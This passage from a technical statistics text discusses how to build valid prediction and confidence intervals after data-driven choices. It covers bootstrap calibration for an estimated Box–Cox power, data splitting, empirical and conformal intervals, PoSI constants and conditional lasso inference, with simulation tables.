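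Their bootstrap finds new multipliers to replace $\pm1.96$. Each simulated data set comes with a true value for a district in original units. The program transforms this value with the re-estimated $\lambda$, subtracts the district's forecast, and divides by the estimated standard error. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results are the multipliers. With $m$ districts, the error in coverage shrinks in proportion to $m^{-3/2}$ instead of $m^{-1}$.

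They tested the intervals on 1,000 simulated data sets with ten districts and five observations in each. When the true transformation was the logarithm, the naive 95% intervals covered 91.7% of the true values. For a similar model of proportions, where the true transformation was the logit, they covered 91.0%. The bootstrap intervals were longer and covered close to 95% in both cases. Ignoring the error in the estimated $\lambda$ explains only part of the shortfall of three to four points. The naive intervals also ignore the error in the estimated mean and variances, and the variance between districts is hard to estimate from only ten districts. These intervals are for a district's typical value, and the shortfall would probably be smaller for a single future observation.

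In another simulation, with 20 districts and three observations in each, Sugasawa and Kubokawa compared the prediction errors of a model that estimates $\lambda$ with those of models that fix the scale in advance. The table shows how much estimating $\lambda$ raised or lowered the total squared error.

| True $\lambda$ | Compared with always using logarithms | Compared with no transformation |
|---|---|---|
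| 0 | +1.0% | −86.0% |
| 0.4 | −5.1% | −54.0% |
| 1 | −18.1% | −10.3% |

Estimating $\lambda$ did 1% worse than taking logarithms when logarithms were right and 18% better when they were furthest from right. For proportions, it did 2.8% worse than a fixed logit when the logit was right and 54.7% better when the logit was furthest from right. A forecaster with no strong reason to prefer one scale therefore loses little by estimating it, provided that the interval accounts for the scale having been estimated and the forecast stays within the range of the data.

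## Choosing on one part of the data and calibrating on another

A bootstrap can re-estimate $\lambda$ on every copy of the data because the estimation follows a fixed rule. For choices made by eye, the analyst can instead reserve part of the data before the analysis begins and later use it to re-estimate the chosen model's parameters or measure its forecast errors.

### What a split saves and costs

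Suppose the analyst in the noise example has 100 observations instead of 50 and again keeps the best five of 40 worthless predictors. The predictors are uncorrelated within each half of the data. The table gives the real forecast error variance and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval under three strategies, calculated as before but with t quantiles.

| Strategy | Real error variance | Half-width of interval | Coverage |
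|---|---|---|---|
| Select and estimate on all 100 | $1.19\sigma^2$ | $1.87\sigma$ | 91% |
| Select on 50, estimate on the other 50 | $1.10\sigma^2$ | $2.11\sigma$ | 95% |
| Select on 50, estimate on all 100 | $1.12\sigma^2$ | $1.96\sigma$ | 93% |

Splitting improves the forecasts here as well as the coverage, because the coefficients are estimated on the second half and the search has not inflated them. Splitting does less well when some predictors matter. A coefficient two standard errors from zero in the full data is only 1.4 standard errors from zero in half the data, so AIC keeps that predictor 50% of the time instead of 72%.

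Faraway (2013), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, sets these gains and losses against each other. The measure is the negative log score, so lower is better. Let $M$ be the model selected from $n$ observations and $M^*$ the model that the same procedure would select with unlimited data. Let $g(D, M)$ be the score of model $M$ with parameters estimated from data $D$, where $D$ is the original data, a fresh data set of the same size, or unlimited data ($\infty$). Averaged over data sets, the score is

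$$g(\infty, M^*) + \underbrace{g(\infty,M)-g(\infty,M^*)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{g(\text{fresh},M)-g(\infty,M)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{g(\text{original},M)-g(\text{fresh},M)}_{\text{reuse}}.$$

The last term corresponds to Kabaila and Mainzer's reuse deficit, but is measured with a score instead of coverage. Splitting the data removes this term but increases the losses from selection and estimation, because each task gets fewer observations.

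Faraway simulated four kinds of analysis. These included full-data analysis, which uses all the observations for every step, and plain splitting, which selects a model on one part of the data and estimates it on the other. A hybrid called SAFE selects on one part and estimates on all the data.

| Choice made from the data | Observations | Plain splitting against full data | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
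| Box–Cox power, from five values | 18 or 48 | Always worse, by 3% to 5% with 48 observations | Often close to full data |
| Variables, by stepwise AIC, from 5 or 15 | 60 | Always worse, mostly by a little | Often better than full data |
| Which outliers to delete | 18 or 48 | Better with heavy-tailed noise and 48 observations, worse with normal noise | Very good |
| Variables for a yes-or-no outcome, from 1, 3 or 5 | 18 or 48 | Better with several real effects, worse with one candidate or no effects | Sometimes better than full data |

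When Faraway also included squares and products of the predictors in the stepwise search, plain splitting tended to perform best, because searching more candidates meant reusing the data more.

Faraway concludes that splitting is better for prediction except in specific circumstances. This goes further than the simulations, in which plain splitting did worse throughout two of the four main scenarios. Faraway argues that a real analysis involves many more choices than a programmed one. The harm from reusing data then has no obvious limit, while the harm from a smaller sample is limited unless the model has nearly as many parameters as there are observations.

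An earlier paper by Faraway reached the opposite conclusion. It automated an eight-step regression analysis, including outlier checks, transformations and variable selection, and ran it on simulated data sets of 50 observations. No strategy gave consistently better-calibrated intervals than using all the data for every step, and splitting the data made the point predictions worse. Using all the data was clearly best for choosing the Box–Cox power, because a wrong power biases every forecast. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier one tested intervals for a mean response and the later one scored whole forecast distributions for new observations.

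Faraway later advised using all the data when the choice is simple or when the number of parameters approaches half the number of observations. For an open-ended search with graphs, Faraway recommends SAFE with two equal halves. An analyst who finds the halves too small may go back to using all the data, which brings back the loss in forecast quality from choosing and fitting on the same data. Faraway does not allow starting with all the data and splitting them later.

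### Forecast errors from moving origins

This advice applies to independent observations. A sales series can't be split into random halves, but a firm can hold back the latest observations, as in the coverage studies. In 1971 W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed doing this repeatedly and setting the forecast interval from the resulting errors. Gardner describes the procedure.

1. Fit a model to the first part of the series.
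2. Forecast from the end of that part and record the errors at each horizon.
3. Add one observation to the first part and refit the model.
4. Repeat until the series ends.

At each horizon, the limits of the interval are the latest forecast plus the quantiles of the errors at that horizon. Chatfield reports that Williams and Goodman used monthly numbers of business telephone lines and got promising results. The errors followed a skewed gamma distribution more closely than a normal one, which did not matter because the method assumes no particular shape. Gardner knew of no applications in the next 17 years and blamed the tedious computation. By 1998 Chatfield thought the method was due for reassessment.

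Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, worked out when empirical prediction intervals are valid. They fit the model to a fixed-length window that moves along the series. With 120 months and a 30-month window, there are 90 one-month-ahead errors. The 80% interval runs from the forecast plus the 10th smallest error to the forecast plus the 82nd smallest. If the model's forecasts are usually too low, most of the errors are positive and both limits move up.

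If the series is stationary and its long-run averages converge, coverage approaches the nominal level as the series grows, for any forecasting method, including human judgement. A trending series therefore needs differencing or a similar adjustment first. The window must not grow, although it does in the original procedure, because the error from estimating parameters would then shrink along the series and the recorded errors would not all come from one distribution.

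Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations with normal noise and forecast them with correct and incorrect models. The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals.

| True process | Forecasting model | Steps ahead | Standard formula | Quantiles of past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | The same | 10 | 74% | 73% |
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | Random walk | 10 | 92% | 76% |
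| Random walk | Autoregression | 10 | 67% | 71% |
| Autoregression, $\phi=0.85$ | The same, plus a constant error of one noise standard deviation | 1 | 59% | 78% |

Calibrating on past errors helps most when the forecast is biased. It helps less at ten steps, where even the right model falls short of the intended coverage. There are only 81 errors there, and neighbouring ones overlap in nine of their ten months, so they hold much less information than 81 independent errors. The interval also has the same width in calm and turbulent periods, because it pools errors from the whole series.

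Lee and Scholtes fixed the model structure in advance. If software instead selects the structure from the whole series, forecasts from early origins use a structure chosen partly from later data, and the recorded errors will tend to be too small. The program should therefore repeat the selection in every window. The selected structure may often change from window to window. Even with all 120 observations, AIC selected the right number of lags in only 72% of simulated series for one process and 53% for another.

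### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which gives a coverage guarantee at any sample size for data without a time order. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) describes the version that uses a split.

1. Divide the data at random into training data and $n$ calibration observations.
2. Select and fit a model on the training data by any method.
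3. Forecast each calibration observation and sort the absolute errors.
4. Let $q$ be the $k$th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
5. The interval for a new observation is its forecast plus or minus $q$.

Suppose a firm has 99 calibration stores and wants a 90% interval. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest error is 17 and the forecast for a new store is 200, the interval is 183 to 217.

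If nothing distinguishes the new store from the 99 calibration stores, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. The interval contains the new store's sales when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of exactly 90% if there are no ties and at least 90% if there are. A 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration errors, because with fewer the formula gives a rank larger than the number of calibration errors.

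The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The argument does not require normal noise or a correct model. In the noise example with 50 observations, the five selected predictors make the real errors 18% larger than the noise alone. With fresh calibration data, a 90% conformal interval would extend about $1.94\sigma$ on either side of the forecast, while the naive interval extends $1.42\sigma$.

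After calibration on separate data, a wrong model gives wider intervals but not lower average coverage. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the model omits price, whose effect varies between stores with the same standard deviation. The 90% interval is then about $\pm23$, compared with $\pm16$ if the model included price. Coverage is still 90% on average over stores, but about 63% for a store whose price raises sales by 20. Dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary between stores, but it does not add the missing price effect to the forecast.

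The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. The coverage of an interval built from one particular set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90% if the set has 99 errors, and about 1 point if it has 999.

### Keeping the narrowest interval

Now suppose the firm fits 20 models to the training data, computes a conformal interval from each, and keeps the narrowest. Each of the 20 procedures has 90% coverage, but the selected interval does not, because an interval can be narrow just because the calibration errors happened to be small. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, prove that with $n$ calibration errors and $K$ models, coverage is at least

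$$\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)(1-\alpha) - \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(2K)}+\tfrac13}{\sqrt n}.$$

The table compares this bound with the coverage in an unfavourable case, where all the models are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Coverage usually falls less with real models, because their errors share the noise in the outcome.

| Models | Coverage with independent errors, $n=99$ | Guaranteed minimum, $n=99$ |
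|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 77% |
| 20 | 84% | 74% |
| 100 | 81% | 71% |

With 999 calibration errors and 20 models, coverage in the same case is 88%. The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. The complexity of the models does not matter because the firm fitted them to other data.

Yang and Kuchibhotla's simplest remedy splits the data into three parts. The first is used to fit the models, the second to choose the model with the narrowest interval, and the third to recompute that model's interval. Because the third part played no role in the choice, the guarantee again holds exactly, but each step has less data. Under smoothness conditions on the errors, the width approaches that of the narrowest interval as the data grow.

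The firm could instead keep the two-way split and raise the nominal level until the lower bound on coverage reaches 90%. With 999 calibration errors and 20 models, it would compute a 95.3% interval from each model and keep the narrowest. With 99 errors, the required level would exceed 100%. Liang and colleagues found that intervals adjusted this way were extremely wide.

#### Including the new observation in the choice

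Liang and colleagues avoid the third split. Choosing the model with the narrowest interval breaks the guarantee because the calibration stores influence the choice and the new store does not. To treat all the stores alike, they try every possible value $y$ for the new store's sales. For each $y$, they add the new store to the calibration data, select the model with the narrowest interval on all $n+1$ observations, and keep $y$ in the prediction set if that model's error on the new store is within the model's limit. The set has at least 90% coverage for any models if the data are exchangeable.

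With 99 absolute calibration errors per model, let $q$ be the winning model's 90th smallest error. Any model whose 89th smallest error is no larger than $q$ might have won had the new store been included. The prediction set combines the intervals $\pm q$ around the forecasts of all these models.

| Model | Forecast | 89th smallest error | 90th smallest error | Interval used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
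| A | 200 | 11.7 | 12.0 | 188 to 212 |
| B | 203 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 191 to 215 |
| C | 215 | 13.1 | 13.5 | None |

Model A is selected, and B could have been selected but C could not. The prediction set runs from 188 to 215, compared with 188 to 212 for the uncorrected interval. The extra width depends on how far apart the forecasts of nearly tied models are, as does the between-model variance in model averaging. If the forecasts are very far apart, the set can consist of separate intervals.

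The extra width becomes negligible in large samples if all the nearly best models give nearly the same forecast. In simulations and on a real data set, Liang and colleagues obtained narrower sets than existing valid methods did.

Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, use another approach, based on stability. A stable selection rule depends only weakly on the particular data, so it is less likely to fit their noise. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) extends model selection to localized conformal prediction, which gives more weight to calibration cases similar to the new one.

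#### Series that change over time

A sales series is generally not exchangeable, since next year's errors may be larger than last year's. If the noise grows by half after the calibration period, a 90% interval based on normal errors covers only about 73% of outcomes. The conformal guarantee then no longer applies, and the only justification for an interval built from past forecast errors is the long-run one that Lee and Scholtes give for stationary series.

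Online conformal methods adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. A simple version with a 90% target lowers the allowed miss rate by 0.9 points after each miss and raises it by 0.1 points after each hit. These changes balance when one outcome in ten is a miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% even if the series changes. This doesn't guarantee a 10% miss rate in any particular month, and the intervals may be too narrow for some time after a sudden change. Hegazy and colleagues extend their method for selecting among intervals to this online setting.

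### Selecting and forecasting without a split

With enough data, a forecaster may not need a split at all. For a model with $k$ coefficients and estimated noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the interval in Leeb's theorem for normal data and random predictors is

$$\hat y \pm z_{\alpha/2}\,\hat\delta, \qquad \hat\delta^2 = \hat\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n+1-k}.$$

The rule selects the model with the smallest $\hat\delta$, and so the narrowest interval. The formula does not correct for the search. In the noise example it gives a variance of $0.74\sigma^2$, almost the same as the ordinary regression formula gives, so coverage is again about 85%.

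Leeb's bound on the harm from the search has explicit constants. With $\#M$ candidate models, the largest of which has $|M|$ coefficients, the probability that the selected interval's coverage, given the data in hand, differs from the nominal level by more than $1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon$ is at most

$$7\,\#M\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-|M|}{2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon+2}\right).$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.69.

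Leeb tested the interval on 2,000 observations with 1,000 explanatory variables in 50 blocks of 20. Including or excluding each block gives more than $10^{15}$ candidate models, which a stepwise program searched by removing one block at a time. When few blocks mattered, the program kept 100 variables in the run that Leeb describes in detail. Over 100 repetitions, the median coverage of the 95% intervals was 94.9% and the lowest was 93.6%. When the effects were spread over most blocks, the program kept 900 variables in the detailed run, and the median coverage was 94.2% and the lowest 92.4%.

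The theorem guarantees much less than this. For 2,000 observations and this candidate set, it guarantees with 95% probability only that coverage is within about 46 percentage points of the nominal level. Guaranteeing coverage within about five points would take some 66,000 observations. Leeb notes that the bounds are conservative because they cover every set of candidates of a given size. The evidence that the interval works at realistic sample sizes therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

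Leeb and Pötscher's negative results for coefficients do not apply here, because an omitted variable acts like extra noise across randomly drawn new cases. Given the data, the selected model's forecast error has a squared mean only about $1/n$ times its variance, even when the model omits important variables. The interval therefore needs only an estimate of the variance. If the firm instead wants a confidence interval for mean sales at one particular price and advertising budget, the effect of an omitted variable does not average out, and the negative results apply.

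## Intervals that hold whatever selection rule was used

Data splitting protects an analyst who sets observations aside before starting. A firm that has already explored all its data cannot do this, and if it made some of its choices by eye, it cannot rerun them on resampled data either. It can still make its interval wide enough for every model it might have chosen. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) worked out the required width for linear regression in *Valid post-selection inference*. Their method is known as PoSI.

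### One multiplier for every model

With $p$ candidate predictors, each subset $M$ of them is a possible model, and the coefficient of predictor $j$ has a separate estimate $\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}$ in each model that includes it. Let $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ be the expected value of that estimate and

$$t_{j\cdot M} = \frac{\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_{j\cdot M}}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_{j\cdot M})}.$$

The PoSI constant $K$ is the smallest number for which

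$$P\Big(\max_{M}\,\max_{j\in M}\,|t_{j\cdot M}|\le K\Big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The analyst can choose a model by a formal rule, by studying plots, or in any other way, even changing their mind halfway through, and then report $\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}\pm K\,\mathrm{SE}$ for each coefficient in it. The intervals are valid because the chosen model is one of the candidates, so its largest $t_{j\cdot M}$ cannot exceed the largest among all of them. That overall maximum is at most $K$ in 95% of data sets, and in those data sets every interval in the chosen model contains its target.

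Ten predictors give 1,023 models with 5,120 coefficients in total. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals hold after every possible selection rule if and only if they cover all of these coefficients at once. Covering them all is necessary because, as *Inference post region selection* (2025) explains, a rule might tend to pick exactly those models whose intervals miss. Berk and colleagues give a plausible example of a rule that needs the full constant. In "significance hunting", the analyst searches for the model that contains the most significant coefficient.

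All the standard errors use one estimate of the noise variance, usually from the regression on all candidate predictors. The selected model's own estimate is unsuitable because the search has already reduced it. $K$ generally has no formula, so a program simulates normal noise many times, records the largest $|t_{j\cdot M}|$ each time, and takes the 95% quantile of those values. Berk and colleagues could do this for up to about 20 predictors.

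### How large the constant gets

The constant is smallest when the predictors are orthogonal, because each coefficient is then the same in every model, leaving only $p$ to cover. It never exceeds Henry Scheffé's limit, which covers every linear combination of the coefficients. The table gives the smallest value and Scheffé's limit for 95% intervals when the noise variance is known.

| Candidate predictors | Orthogonal predictors | Scheffé's limit |
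|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 5.60 |
| 40 | 3.22 | 7.47 |

In the example where an analyst keeps the best five of 40 noise predictors, at least one of the five ordinary 95% intervals misses zero in 87% of data sets. If the intervals instead use a multiplier of 3.22, this happens in 5% of data sets.

For orthogonal predictors the constant grows like $\sqrt{2\log p}$. If every pair of predictors has the same correlation, it grows at most twice as fast. With other patterns of correlation it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt p$. Suppose sales are pure noise and advertising is almost exactly the sum of 100 unrelated control variables. The analyst always keeps advertising in the model but chooses which controls to omit. The t statistic for advertising is then the sum of the omitted controls' t statistics, divided by the square root of the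 number omitted. If the analyst omits only the controls with t statistics above 0.61, about 27 of them, advertising gets a t statistic of about 6.4 although it has no effect on sales.

In this design the constant is about $0.636\sqrt p$ when $p$ is large. Berk and colleagues prove that the constant cannot exceed about $0.866\sqrt p$ in the limit for any design, but they do not know whether any design reaches that bound.

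An analyst can lower the constant by restricting the set of candidate models before looking at the response. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) shows that the constant can be much smaller if only small models are allowed. With 40 predictors and at most five in any model, the allowed models contain 3.7 million coefficients in total. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among them gives a constant of 5.7, compared with Scheffé's 7.5.

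The guarantee covers only the choice of predictors. If the analyst also used the data to choose a Box–Cox power or delete outliers, the constant does not account for those choices. Berk and colleagues also treat the predictors as fixed, which rules out autoregressions, where past values of the series are the predictors.

### What the interval is meant to contain

The target $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ is the coefficient in the best linear approximation that uses only the predictors in $M$. If the model leaves out a relevant variable, the target changes.

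In the advertising example, the firm wants an interval for one coefficient and chooses between two models. When the estimates of the price and advertising effects have a correlation of 0.8, the PoSI constant is 2.20, which makes the interval 12% wider than the usual one. If the true price coefficient is two standard errors from zero, the effect of advertising at a fixed price falls inside the naive interval 70% of the time and inside the PoSI interval 74% of the time. The PoSI guarantee still holds, because whenever the firm drops price, the target becomes the effect of advertising without adjusting for price.

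Berk and colleagues defend this target for regressions that describe associations. In their hypothetical example, younger people are less likely than older people to buy a high-tech gadget, but more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. A regression on age alone answers a different question from a regression on age and income, and it may be more useful if income is hard to measure. They accept that the full model's coefficients are the right target when the equation is meant to describe how the data arose.

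Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher (2014), in *Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors*, object that the PoSI target is random, since it depends on which model the data select, and that analysts who use different selection rules have different targets. They see little reason to want anything but the full model's coefficients if that model is correct and the analyst can estimate it. The PoSI target is easier to justify when the full model is wrong or has more predictors than observations. But then the full regression does not give a valid noise estimate, and the analyst needs another source, such as repeated measurements under identical conditions.

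### From coefficients to forecasts

Bachoc and colleagues consider the target more natural for prediction, because every model forecasts the same quantity. They extend the method to the mean response at given predictor values, such as mean sales for a store with a particular price and advertising budget. Each candidate model has one t statistic for its forecast of that mean, and the constant is the 95% quantile of the largest. The constant depends on all the store's characteristics, even those the selected model omits. If the firm has not measured the omitted ones, it must use a larger constant that allows for any values they might have.

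They then used simulations to search for the true coefficients that give the lowest coverage, with ten predictors, five selection methods and a nominal level of 95%. With 100 observations, the lowest coverage was 84% to 90% for the naive intervals and at least 99% for the PoSI intervals.

With 20 observations, coverage depended on the target. The PoSI intervals again had at least 99% coverage for the best approximation at the 20 observed predictor settings. Forecasters usually care more about the best approximation for the population that new cases come from. For that target, after the lasso with a cross-validated penalty, coverage on one data set fell to 18% for the naive interval and 48% for the PoSI interval. The lasso often dropped variables with sizeable effects, which made the two targets differ more. The guarantee for every selection rule therefore holds exactly only at the observed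 settings. For the population, it holds in large samples for rules that rarely drop variables with real effects.

Bachoc and colleagues warn that these are confidence intervals for a mean, not prediction intervals for a new response, where selection matters less because the response has its own noise. The table compares the naive intervals with intervals that use Scheffé's limit, which allows for the worst possible selection rule. It assumes ten predictors, a known noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a selected model that omits no real effect.

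| Standard error of the estimated mean | Confidence interval, naive | Confidence interval, worst case | Prediction interval, naive | Prediction interval, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2\sigma$ | $\pm0.39\sigma$ | $\pm0.86\sigma$ | $\pm2.0\sigma$ | $\pm2.3\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | $\pm1.96\sigma$ | $\pm4.3\sigma$ | $\pm2.8\sigma$ | $\pm5.1\sigma$ |

When the estimate is precise, protection against every selection rule more than doubles the width of the confidence interval but widens the prediction interval by only 15%. When the estimate is imprecise, the prediction interval also becomes nearly twice as wide. If the model omits a real effect, the prediction interval must be wider still, because the noise variance from the full regression does not include that effect.

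### Conditioning on the selection

PoSI does not use information about how the analyst chose the model. The method in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) uses this information. Its intervals must have 95% coverage among the data sets that lead to the same model. Data splitting also meets this requirement, but the lasso method uses all the data for both selection and estimation. For normal data and a lasso penalty fixed in advance, it works as follows.

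1. Write the event that the lasso selects these variables, with these signs, as a list of linear inequalities in the responses.
2. Split the responses into the estimate of interest and a remainder that is independent of it.
3. Hold the remainder fixed. The inequalities then limit the estimate to a range.
4. Given the selection, the estimate therefore follows a normal distribution truncated to that range.
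5. The interval consists of all true values that a 5% test based on this truncated distribution does not reject.

Suppose there is a single predictor, and the lasso keeps it only if its estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. If the predictor is kept and its estimate is positive, the estimate's distribution is truncated to values above two standard errors. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals in standard errors.

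| Estimate | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −35 to 3.1 |

An estimate far above the threshold of 2 would have passed anyway, so the interval hardly changes. But if the estimate is 2.1, which only just passes, we cannot rule out a true effect of −30. With that effect, the lasso would almost never select the predictor with a positive sign, but whenever it did, the estimate would be just above 2.

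Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the expected length of these intervals is always infinite because the truncation range is bounded on at least one side. Most of the intervals can still be short, but the length exceeded by 0.1% of them is about ten times the length exceeded by 1%.

Conditioning on less can shorten the intervals. If the analyst conditions on the selected variables but not their signs, the estimate in the example can be below −2 or above 2, and the interval is never longer than 7.9 standard errors. With $k$ selected variables, this requires combining the ranges for up to $2^k$ patterns of signs. In simulations by Kivaranovic and Leeb, the expected length was still typically infinite unless the lasso dropped or kept almost all the variables. *More powerful post-selection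 inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) considers conditioning only on the variable of interest being in the model, which allows the estimate to fall in a wider range.

Bachoc and colleagues compared the conditional intervals with PoSI intervals for one coefficient after lasso selection with a fixed penalty. Their setup had ten predictors, 100 observations and a known noise variance.

| Predictors | Interval | Median length | Length exceeded by 10% |
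|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | PoSI | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Independent | Conditional | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| Correlated | PoSI | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Correlated | Conditional | 1.42 | 14.3 |

The PoSI intervals were valid for any selection rule but usually not much longer than the conditional intervals, and they were far shorter when predictors were correlated. Conditional intervals are easier to compute when there are many predictors, but their validity depends on the exact selection rule. When Bachoc and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, as analysts commonly do, the lowest coverage of nominal 80% conditional intervals fell to 31% with two predictors and 100 observations. Later versions of the conditional method allow for cross-validation but require much more computation.

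### Prediction intervals compared

Dustin and Clarke (2023), in *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's*, compared several remedies on forecasts of new observations. They simulated 25 independent predictors, of which four had real effects, and selected variables stepwise by AIC or BIC. They then computed five nominal 95% prediction intervals:

- The standard formula for the selected model, which is the naive interval.
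- The same formula with a larger multiplier in place of 1.96. To find it, they repeatedly split the data at random, fitted the model to one part, and looked for the multiplier that gave 95% coverage on the other.
- A bootstrap interval that repeats the selection on 500 resamples and adds noise.
- A smoothed bootstrap interval, centred on the average of the resampled forecasts.
- An interval from Bayesian model averaging.

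None of these is a true PoSI interval. Dustin and Clarke describe the larger multiplier as in the spirit of the PoSI constant, but it is calibrated to one selection rule, so its coverage is not guaranteed under others. The table gives coverage, with average width in brackets. The first four rows use AIC for selection, and BIC gave nearly the same results.

| Interval | 50 observations | 100 observations | 200 observations |
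|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 88% (3.6) | 91% (3.6) | 92% (3.7) |
| Larger multiplier | 98% (5.5) | 93% (4.1) | 93% (4.0) |
| Bootstrap | 99% (8.8) | 92% (3.8) | 91% (3.6) |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 100% (14.2) | 95% (4.4) | 93% (4.0) |
| Bayesian averaging | 89% (4.0) | 93% (3.7) | 92% (3.7) |

With 50 observations, the naive interval missed more than twice as often as it should have, and averaging barely helped. The bootstrap intervals were two to four times as wide as the naive one. A resample of size 50 contains only about 32 distinct observations, and a search through 25 predictors can fit those almost perfectly. This probably explains why the resampled forecasts varied so much. The larger multiplier, 2.95, also gave too much coverage, but it widened the interval much less.

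The differences were small by 100 observations. Each coverage figure comes from 500 new observations, so its standard error is about one percentage point even without variation between data sets. Gaps of one or two points are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Dustin and Clarke recommend the larger multiplier for moderate samples and the standard formula for large ones.

The design favours the standard formula in one respect, because any reasonable selection rule would keep the four real coefficients. These were between 4 and 6.5, with a noise standard deviation of 0.93, so even with 50 observations they were about 30 standard errors or more from zero. The simulation therefore measures the damage from reusing the data but not the damage from choosing a wrong model.

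Dustin and Clarke also simulated counts of successes in 30 trials, with much weaker effects. They included a common shortcut that converts a confidence interval for the mean into a range of counts, which ignores the randomness of the count itself. After selection by AIC, the shortcut's coverage fell from 51% with 50 observations to 37% with 200, because a confidence interval shrinks as data accumulate. The standard prediction formula had 83% coverage with 50 observations and 94% with 100 or 200. With 50 observations, the larger multiplier gave 97% coverage and an average width of 15.6. The smoothed bootstrap interval had an average width of 28.3, nearly the full possible range of 0 to 30.
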